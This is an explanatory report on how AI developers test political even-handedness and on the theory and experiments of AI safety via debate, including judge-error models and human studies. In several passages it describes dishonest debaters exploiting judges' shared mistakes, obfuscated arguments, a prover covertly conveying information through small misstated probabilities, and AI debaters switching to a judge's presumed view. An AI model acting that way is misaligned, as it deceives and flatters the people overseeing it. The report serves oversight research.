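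### What the laboratories aim for

AI companies say in their published policies that models should be both truthful and even-handed, but their political tests mostly measure even-handedness. Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that Claude should be factually accurate on any topic and represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Part of Claude's training rewards outputs that fit written character traits, one of which is avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues about which "reasonable people can disagree". A written rule like this reduces the influence of individual raters' politics, but someone must still decide which issues it covers.

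Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair request similar work from opposing political positions, such as one essay for a policy and one against it. An AI grader checks whether the two outputs are equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

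Newer Claude models score higher on even-handedness. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave a score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The site also ran its own small test, in which a grader from another company judged Sonnet and Haiku even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 mirror-prompt pairs.

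None of Anthropic's three measures compares the outputs with a reference label for truth, so two equally thorough essays with equally serious errors could both get full marks. Agreement between graders doesn't establish accuracy either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. AI graders may agree more often because they apply the instructions more carefully, or because they share blind spots. They also sometimes interpreted the instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed although one output had sidestepped the request.

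OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checks answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Strongly worded prompts still drew moderate bias, and even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

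Under OpenAI's standard, a model's "factual grounding must remain neutral" whatever the slant of the prompt. A system would violate this standard by telling believers and disbelievers different things about the same claim, but it could tell both the same falsehood and still be consistent.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports how closely the outputs of six models matched the positions of political parties. The models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Most of them usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The middle is different in another country, so this kind of neutrality depends on the parties used for comparison, much as a reward depends on the rater pool.

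### When balance misstates a fact

Critics object that a system trained to be balanced may present a settled fact as an open question. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a response to the company's first published rules for its models' behaviour, says being "vaguely both sidesist" is inadequate when the stakes are high. It recommends that models separate empirical claims from value judgments, so that they can be firm about facts while remaining balanced on values.

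The companies can reply that their rules already require balance only on open questions. Anthropic requires accuracy on every topic, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that an August 2026 update to its rules clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Under such rules, a model asked why members of Congress gave themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022 should answer that their salaries did not change, and it need not present the other side.

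Separating facts from values works well for claims that records can settle. It helps less with the Sanders claim, where the main dispute is over how well Medicare for All would control costs. That dispute is empirical, so the separation would not resolve it. If the developer uses raters' agreement to decide which questions are settled, a mistake the raters share will be treated as fact, while a well-supported finding that many raters reject will get the balanced treatment meant for open questions.

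## What does the theory of debate assume about its judge?

Training on raters' choices teaches an AI system what its raters believe. Debate is meant to do better by asking the judge only small questions that people can answer correctly. Researchers have proved that honest debaters can win under certain conditions, but the proofs define the correct answer by the judge's verdicts. They can allow for random errors by the judge, but they offer far less protection against errors that many judges share, and no way to decide which of two competent fact-checkers is right.

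### Human judgment as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out a model that much of the later theory uses. It starts with M, a set of written instructions for answering a question. If the question is whether caffeine helps college students learn, M might be to search for studies, discard any with clear flaws and combine the results of the rest. Some of these steps need human judgment, which the model represents as an oracle, O. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Given a small question, such as whether a particular study has a clear flaw, O returns 1 for yes or 0 for no.

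Following M may take far more steps than people could check, so two AI systems compete. In one version of the protocol, the prover writes out every step, the critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge answers the same number of questions however long the argument is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game an honest prover can defeat any critic if the correct answer is yes, and an honest critic can defeat any prover if it is no. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, and the honest side needs only slightly more than it would take to follow M.

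But "the correct answer" here means the answer that M produces when O answers its questions. Suppose M is judging the claim that members of Congress gave themselves a 21% pay rise, and its last query to O is whether a 21% rise in office budgets makes the claim partly true. PolitiFact's verdict implies no, and Snopes's implies yes. The theorem therefore guarantees that an honest debater can win by defending False if PolitiFact is the oracle, or Mostly False if Snopes is. O supplies the reference labels, and the theorem does not establish whether they match the ground truth.

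The model also gives the debaters access to O, because a capable AI system can learn to predict what people will say. On a disputed step, debate therefore rewards predicting the judge's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

The outcome of a debate can depend heavily on a few human answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to read only a tiny part of a debate, and that this part grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This saves human time, but it leaves few other answers to offset a mistake.

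Debate theory treats human judgment as a black box, or oracle, because nobody can write it out as a program. Computer scientists have long known how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but the classic methods need an exact definition of the problem. Competition between two debaters gets around this requirement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) keeps the oracle but uses a single prover. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of this single-prover method works when M gives the same result even if a small share of the oracle's answers is corrupted.

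### When the oracle answers with a probability

Different people give different answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also study an oracle that draws a fresh answer each time, returning 1 with some probability. The prover must state that probability. In their caffeine example, the prover excludes a study as flawed and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study. The prover wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

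In this version, the prover has to get the split right, so neither the majority nor the minority counts as mistaken. If nobody objects, a random draw in the stated proportions, which neither debater controls, decides whether the argument continues with the study or without it. The answer to the whole question is yes if M would end in yes more than two-thirds of the time, and no if it would do so less than one-third of the time. The theorem guarantees nothing between those limits. If the conclusion depended entirely on one judgment, a 75% majority would settle it, but a 60% majority would not.

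Small errors can also add up over a long argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and each is independently wrong 1% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of such arguments contain at least one error. A dishonest prover could exploit this by misstating every probability slightly. Each misstatement would be too small for anyone to prove, but together they could change the result.

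Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far small changes in the oracle can move the outcome. If O′ is any other oracle, then:

change in the probability that M ends in yes ≤ K × largest change in the probability of yes on any one question

K measures how sensitive M is to changes in each step's chance of being right. In the example with 100 steps, lowering that chance from 100% to 99% lowers the chance of success from 100% to 37%. A change of 0.01 lowers the chance of success by 0.63, so K must be at least 63. If M succeeded whenever most of the 100 steps were right, the same change would make practically no difference, and K would be below 2.

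The number of human answers needed to settle an objection grows with the square of K, because a larger K requires the judge to estimate the disputed probability more precisely. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to one disputed question. Proofs like this are rarely written to keep such constants small, so that figure doesn't indicate how many answers a practical system would need. The growth with K matters more, because it means that checking an argument in which every step is critical takes a very large number of human answers.

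### Random slips and shared mistakes

Repeating a question works well against random errors, which seem to explain much of the disagreement among Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers. In the 100-step example, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.03%. The share of runs with at least one error then falls from 63% to about 3%.

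When most experts are wrong, asking more of them makes the majority answer less likely to be right, as with raters who share a false belief. If 60% of experts are wrong, one chosen at random has a 40% chance of being right, but the majority of 1,001 has a chance of less than one in a billion. The theorem still holds, because this wrong answer is the one that M produces with that oracle.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the probabilistic oracle only partly addresses human fallibility. They leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly, and suggest modelling its errors as either a limited but arbitrary set of questions or questions picked at random. Errors on contested claims seem closer to the first model, because people's mistakes cluster in particular subjects and a debater can steer the debate towards those subjects.

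### Letting a debater overrule the judge

A more general model treats people as a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. M then has to sample enough answers to correct for random variation, and find other questions to ask wherever people are systematically wrong. Finding those questions is much harder, because whoever writes M would have to know where that happens.

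Buhl and colleagues suggest that debaters might be allowed to block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. One version assumes that people get at most a small share ε of questions wrong, though nobody knows which. The critic may mark up to that share of questions as unreliable, and it answers any marked question the debate reaches in place of the judge. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the prover would win exactly when it had an argument that could survive errors in any such share of the answers. An argument based on 99 studies might survive, while one based on a single judgment would fail if the critic marked that question.

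The difficulty is deciding which questions the share refers to. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could learn to steer every debate into that 1%, and the judge could then be wrong every time. A developer can observe which questions debates reach, so it could instead measure the share among those. It would then have to assume that people are reliable on those questions, however strange they are.

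The veto can also be too strong. Questions about how well Medicare for All would control costs make up far less than 1% of everything people are asked, so a critic could mark all of them and defeat every argument on the subject, including the correct ones.

Nobody has a good way to choose ε either, because the questions that most need debate are those without known answers. A developer could give a sample of questions to larger teams with more time and see how often the usual judges disagree with those teams. Or it could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, but this would base ε on the system's usefulness rather than on how often people are wrong.

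Fact-checkers' records suggest that ε might have to be fairly large for the kinds of claims they check. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed on about 11% of the pairs that remained after the manual check. If one organisation was wrong in each disagreement, their average error rate was at least 5%. But many of these disagreements were over standards, and it isn't obvious that either side was wrong.

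### Protocols that consult the judge last

In the simplest protocol, the prover has to write out the whole argument. Recursive debate avoids this by splitting a claim into subclaims and following only one of them at each stage, but it has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The prover divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of these claims is false. Neither can find out which without factoring the number, which may be impractical.

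*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic with an estimator, which assigns probabilities to the subclaims. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither system can find the flaw, the estimator can give the subclaims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

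The judge answers only in the last round, when the protocol compares the estimator's final probability with the judge's answer. In earlier rounds, the protocol checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose the final subclaim is false but people reliably believe it. An estimator that gives it a 10% chance of being true loses 0.9 points if the prover calls this too low, while one that predicts the judge's mistake with certainty loses nothing. The paper sometimes calls O the "ground-truth oracle", which assumes that the judge doesn't make such mistakes.

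The protocol works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. This requirement limits what the protocol can confirm, but it doesn't weaken the protection against false arguments, because a prover with an unstable argument loses on average even if its conclusion is correct. The paper defends the requirement by arguing that people should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after an error in the main theorem.

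Stability does not help when a claim depends entirely on one contested question. If the claim is true exactly when one subclaim is true, a small change in the subclaim's probability changes the claim's probability by the same amount. Such an argument is very stable by the paper's definition, but the protocol will return whatever the judge says about the subclaim.

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and answers each one. The critic can win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge checks the last one. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This is a stronger result than the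 one for prover-estimator debate.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it, and the prover says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the prover has mislabelled at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of finding a mistake, and 16 checks have about a 99% chance. But if the prover says only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake would overturn the majority, and the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

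This works well if the judge reads each paper correctly. But suppose that all 66 papers support the claim and the judge would misread three of them. A truthful prover would have a 52% chance of being wrongly judged to have lied during the 16 checks. A prover that anticipated the three mistakes could say that only 63 papers support the claim. It would still have a clear majority and would never be caught, provided the developer allowed slightly more sensitivity. The reward therefore favours reporting what the judge will say, even though both provers reach the same correct conclusion.

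Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better for these arguments. Further progress would require some assumption about how people reach their answers. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgment, but leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

### What the safety case asks of people

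Buhl and colleagues describe what a developer would have to establish before relying on such theorems. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, concerns an AI agent doing AI research inside a company. The developer would have to show that the protocol gives nearly the same answers as a complete debate, in which judges consider every possible line of argument, and that the complete debate would usually reach the truth. The theorems do not cover the second claim, because it concerns whether the judge's answers are true.

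The safety case uses an AI simulation of human judges, so it needs limits on both people's systematic errors about reality and the simulation's systematic errors about people. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. They suggest testing people in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other subjects. For subjects without known answers, developers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish.

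They make the task easier by excluding questions that involve value judgments. This would rule out some of the disputes that divide fact-checkers, but drawing the line is hard even in technical work. One of their sample tasks is to determine which rule for storing context is "appropriate" for a piece of software. Another part of the plan requires judging whether a research paper is "informative" relative to the original question. Two competent engineers could agree about each storage rule's speed and memory use, yet disagree about which is appropriate. Similarly, two fact-checkers can agree about a study and give a politician different ratings.

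### Learning from a judge who errs

Most theorems about debate describe the best strategies for debaters that already know how the judge behaves. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask how many mistakes debaters make while still learning this from the judge's verdicts. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best learner with a fixed strategy makes in the worst case if the judge never errs. If the judge misjudges k rounds, then for some problems every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to k × d. Each extra misjudged round therefore raises this minimum ten times as much when d is 10 as when d is 1.

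In ordinary online learning, a system makes a prediction and then receives a label, which is occasionally wrong. The system's long-run error rate can approach the share of wrong labels. A debater learns only whether the judge found a particular exchange convincing, which doesn't directly show whether the debater's answer was right.

In one of the paper's examples, two debaters each choose between two arguments, and the judge reaches the right verdict in three of the four possible exchanges. Debaters that choose at random can learn the right answer from the majority of verdicts, and on average they make fewer than nine mistakes in total, however long they continue. But if something corrupts a third of the rounds so that their verdicts are always wrong, the judge is right only half the time (2/3 × 3/4). The verdicts then contain no information about the answer, and the debaters are also wrong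 half the time.

Lechner and colleagues constructed these problems as worst cases, so real judges may do less damage. They also proved that for any problem with a finite d, some strategy makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. Both results apply even to debaters that cooperate in learning from the judge.

Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, a result cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Carro and colleagues' human judges did become more accurate after reading debates, so this theoretical failure need not be the usual outcome. Still, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out.

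A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a fair debate either. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examine how debaters can still choose which true facts to present, how to frame them and in what order, even when their reports are accurate and the right side wins. The probabilistic protocol gives debaters more freedom, because it has to tolerate small inaccuracies in the prover's stated probabilities. Holland and colleagues show that a prover can use these inaccuracies to convey information about a matter the judge was never asked to assess. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent bias across several rounds, which reduces the problem but gives the judge more work.

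For example, if a debate about Sanders's statement on Medicare for All were only over whether the study contained the $2 trillion figure, the judge would reach the correct verdict but might never hear about the other scenario.

### Does breaking a claim down remove the disagreement?

The best defence of the oracle model is that debaters break a contested claim into smaller questions until they reach one on which almost everyone agrees, so people never have to judge the claim as a whole. In an example from the paper on prover-estimator debate, two systems argue about whether a large software change is correct. They narrow the dispute to one function, then to a call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company uses. The judge can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

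Many of the fact-checkers' disputes would, at first, break down into smaller questions just as well. Snopes and PolitiFact agreed that congressional salaries had not risen and that office budgets had, and Lee and colleagues counted only one real contradiction between the two organizations. This is good evidence that an oracle built from professional fact-checkers would be reliable on many small factual questions.

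Someone still has to combine the answers. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on a rule, such as "the claim is true if most of the papers support it". Fact-checkers often have no such agreement. One rule applied to the two facts about Congress gives False because salaries did not rise, and another gives Mostly False because something related did. Breaking the claim down moves the disagreement from O, the judge's answers, to M, the instructions for using them. The theorems apply whichever instructions the developer chooses.

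Disputes over wording can also remain after a question is divided into smaller ones. Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed about whom Ben Carson meant by "anyone", which is already a small question, and dividing it further would not have resolved their disagreement. Short texts don't guarantee agreement either. The online workers who judged Wikipedia passages for Thorne and colleagues did not always agree.

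Debaters can even hide an ambiguity by splitting an argument into subclaims. Buhl and colleagues warn that an argument may define the same term differently in different subclaims. For example, "raise" might mean any increase in the money that Congress votes for its own offices in one subclaim, and higher pay for members in another. Each subclaim could be true by its own definition, while together they support a false conclusion. A judge who saw only one of them could not notice the difference. Cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater must give consistent answers, can catch this, but prover-estimator debate currently has no such check.

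Predictions are harder still. The Sanders claim breaks down neatly into the results of the study's two scenarios, but the judge then has to decide how likely strong cost control is. That question might divide into others about past reforms, hospital prices and political pressure on Congress, and a judge who had considered the evidence on each would probably give a better estimate. But experts could agree on every piece of evidence and still disagree about how strongly it bears on a plan that nobody has tried. The UK AI Security Institute warns that current theorems provide no guarantees "for problems where no perfect answer exists". It wants researchers to define honesty as something weaker than correctness, so that a debate could at least return the AI system's real best guess.

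A developer can avoid some of these disputes by asking for an explanation instead of a rating. For the Sanders claim, the system could report that experts considered the more expensive scenario at least as plausible. People can agree on that report even if they disagree about Medicare, because it only describes what experts think. But it would not tell a developer which scenario was more likely, and debate would have no agreed verdict for training the system to answer that question.

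## Does debate bring judges with opposing beliefs closer to the truth?

In experiments, reading a debate between two AI systems makes people somewhat more accurate, including people who start with mistaken beliefs. But in the two studies that asked about judges' beliefs beforehand, 30% and 42% of verdicts were still wrong after a debate. It isn't clear that debate brings judges with opposing beliefs closer together. The judges were also members of the public, and although they held strong opinions, they may differ from fact-checkers who disagree with each other.

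### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19. They chose as judges 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed 121 claims, selected partly because people's beliefs might affect their verdicts. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking aerosols. The reference labels came from a dataset whose creators had checked each claim against scientific papers.

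Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate session, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In a consultancy session, a single copy argued for an assigned side, which was wrong about half the time. The AI systems could cite sources, but the judges had no access to them. The judge then gave a final verdict and confidence. The analysis covered 448 sessions of each kind.

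Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while it fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy, a difference of 15.2 points. Among sceptics, it was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference of 4.7 points.

Mainstream judges and sceptics gained almost the same amount of accuracy from a debate, 6.9 and 7.0 points. The paper's abstract presents 15.2 and 4.7 points as improvements in accuracy, but these are the differences between debate and consultancy for each group. The 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), so the study does not establish that debate works better than consultancy for sceptics. It also does not establish that debate's advantage over consultancy is larger for mainstream judges (p = 0.13).

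The 15.2-point difference is so large mainly because mainstream judges abandoned a correct verdict in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. They corrected a mistake in about 15.5% of sessions of both kinds.

Sceptics resisted bad arguments better. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, mainstream judges gave in 61% of the time and sceptics 39%. Stubbornness alone doesn't explain this, because sceptics who started with the wrong answer accepted a correct consultant's argument almost as often as mainstream judges did (72% against 78%). Each percentage comes from only 40 to 76 sessions.

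Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the result, where a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reported 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After consultancy, judges would have scored better by always reporting 50%. Even after debate, judges who were more than 80% confident tended to be overconfident.

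Firmly held mistakes were the hardest to correct. Debate changed the minds of 62% of judges who were wrong with low confidence, but only 33% of those who were wrong with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the high-confidence mistakes, though the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then invited only 51 of the 68 judges to the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were so more practised and probably more careful, which may explain some of the 10-point difference in final accuracy. The 6.9-point gain during the debate sessions still holds, but it was measured in a selected group.

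The honest debater may also have had an unusually easy job. The researchers gave the true side factual sources and the false side misinformation, which they often had to search unreliable websites to find. On a contested claim, both debaters could cite respectable sources.

### AI judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the claims as if it were a human participant, with instructions describing that person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they did not. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

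After consultancy, personas made GPT-4o agree more often with the human judges it was imitating, 64.7% of the time compared with 52.2% without a persona. After debate, personas made it more accurate but did not increase its agreement with the human judges, which was 66.1% with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. Some plans, such as the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, would use an AI simulation of human judges. A developer who tested such a simulation only for accuracy could miss how poorly it predicted people's verdicts.

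### Ten unfamiliar technologies

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by giving each participant only one debate or consultancy session. Of the 507 participants, 261 judged alone and most of the rest discussed their verdicts in groups. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics they expected to be unfamiliar to participants, including mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft.

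Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific ones. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose between the specific statements again.

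Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028). With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Consultancy still raised participants' average confidence more than debate did (from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68).

People evidently learned something useful from the debates. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%) switched to the wrong one. Confusion alone could have raised accuracy towards 50%, since the starting accuracy of 41.3% was worse than guessing, but confused people would have abandoned right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

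The direct comparison with consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate, but with groups of 92 and 80 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to 24 points.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had revised their broader beliefs or only learned one fact. Another 89 participants read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question on a related one, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate extends to related questions, because the score is close to the 57.6% in the main debate condition. But 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing, so the result does not settle whether the benefit extends that far.

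Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. When the researchers gave them no beliefs to adopt, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training, so they had less to gain from the true side's arguments, and the false side's arguments could still mislead them.

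### Do the two groups converge?

The table compares judges by their starting beliefs. The COVID-19 study's two groups are mainstream judges and sceptics. The technology study's are judges who started with the correct general belief and judges who started with the mistaken one. Carro and colleagues assigned these beliefs to Claude Sonnet 4 through its instructions.

| Judges and method | Accuracy with mainstream or correct belief | Accuracy with sceptical or mistaken belief | Gap between groups |
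|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19, debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 2 → 2 points |
| People, COVID-19, consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4 → 8 points, with sceptics ahead |
| People, technology, debate | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 42 → 26 points |
| People, technology, consultancy | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 23 → 24 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, technology, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 → 85 points |
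| Claude Sonnet 4, technology, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% | 81 → 54 points |

In the COVID-19 debates, sceptical and mainstream judges both became more accurate, but the gap between them stayed the same. Although the two groups disagreed about vaccines and the origin of the virus, sceptics started out only two points less accurate on these particular claims, so the gap had little room to narrow.

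Two groups of judges can be about equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If one group is right about 71.1% of claims and the other about 69.0%, they could agree on as few as 40% of claims or as many as 98%, depending on how many mistakes they share. To find out whether debate reduces disagreement, researchers would have to compare the two groups' verdicts on the same claims.

The technology debates provide better evidence of convergence, since the gap between the human groups shrank by 16 points. But the groups were small, and a 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 3 points wider to 35 points narrower. The debates also corrected a similar share of each group's mistakes: 6 of 18 among people with the correct general belief and 13 of 36 among the others. The second group improved more because it had twice as many mistakes to correct. After the debates, its members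 were still right only 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Claude Sonnet 4 moved in the opposite direction. Debate made it slightly more accurate when it had the correct general belief and slightly less accurate when it had the mistaken one, as if each version had favored arguments for what it already believed. In contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the mistaken belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may partly reflect how the models interpreted their instructions, which told them to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if given good enough reasons.

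Consultancy brought the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 much closer together, but their combined accuracy fell from 51.5% to 48.0%. Both versions became more willing to accept whatever the consultant argued. A developer who looked only at whether judges agreed more often could mistake this deference for progress towards the truth.

### How many errors remain

After the COVID-19 debates, judges still got about 134 of the 448 verdicts wrong, roughly a fifth fewer than before. After the technology debates, they got 39 of 92 wrong, just over a quarter fewer than before. A developer who trained on these verdicts would have rewarded the dishonest debater in about 30% of the COVID-19 verdicts and 42% of the technology verdicts.

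Whether training could work despite judges' errors depends on whether those errors are random or concentrated on a few subjects, where dishonest debaters might usually win. The overall accuracy figures don't show which is the case.

A developer could discard verdicts from hesitant judges. When Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts of people who had read a debate and then judged the same subtopic, 61.3% were right. Among verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. On subjects where people hold confident false beliefs, the filter could discard correct verdicts and keep incorrect ones.

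### When judges expect the AI to be right

The consultants in these studies argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so judges had good reason to distrust them. Most AI systems that people use are right much more often, which gives judges a reason to defer to them.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge an AI's answers when they know it is sometimes wrong. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for each of two answers, read GPT-4's answer and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgment. The researchers told them that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual accuracy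 was 75%.

Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups were right slightly less often than they would have been by accepting every answer the AI gave.

Online research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports an existing belief. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. GPT-4 also suggested research questions, but when its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct one.

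Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a chatbot did better than the chatbot alone or people without it. On factual questions, participants who got the answer wrong had sent the chatbot more messages on average (5.6) than those who got it right (4.5). This suggests that people often succeeded by relying on their own knowledge when they could and trusting the chatbot otherwise, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If the first explanation is right, the advantage would disappear once judges had no knowledge that the AI lacked.

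Recchia and colleagues' extended 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment closer to debate. 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, and half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while the AI alone scored 75%. The arguments had no significant overall benefit, but people who had read them did better on the questions the AI had answered wrongly and, in general, moved less towards the AI's answer.

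This fits the hope that hearing both sides protects people from a mistaken adviser. But the result comes from an exploratory analysis. The AI was also wrong on only one question in four, so the benefit had little effect on overall accuracy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by reading a leading model's preferred answer. They also warn that their results may not apply to full debates or expert judges.

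### Debates with no recorded answer

All these experiments needed reference labels to measure accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, instead held debates on 145 questions that had none. Most were moral dilemmas, and a few were disputed questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

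In one experiment, researchers first recorded which position each of four AI models consistently preferred. They then let each model choose a side to defend, after describing a judge who would probably disagree with its usual position. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, but they rarely switched without a description of the judge. Two debaters arguing over a contested claim might therefore both tell the judge what the judge already believes, unless they are assigned opposite sides.

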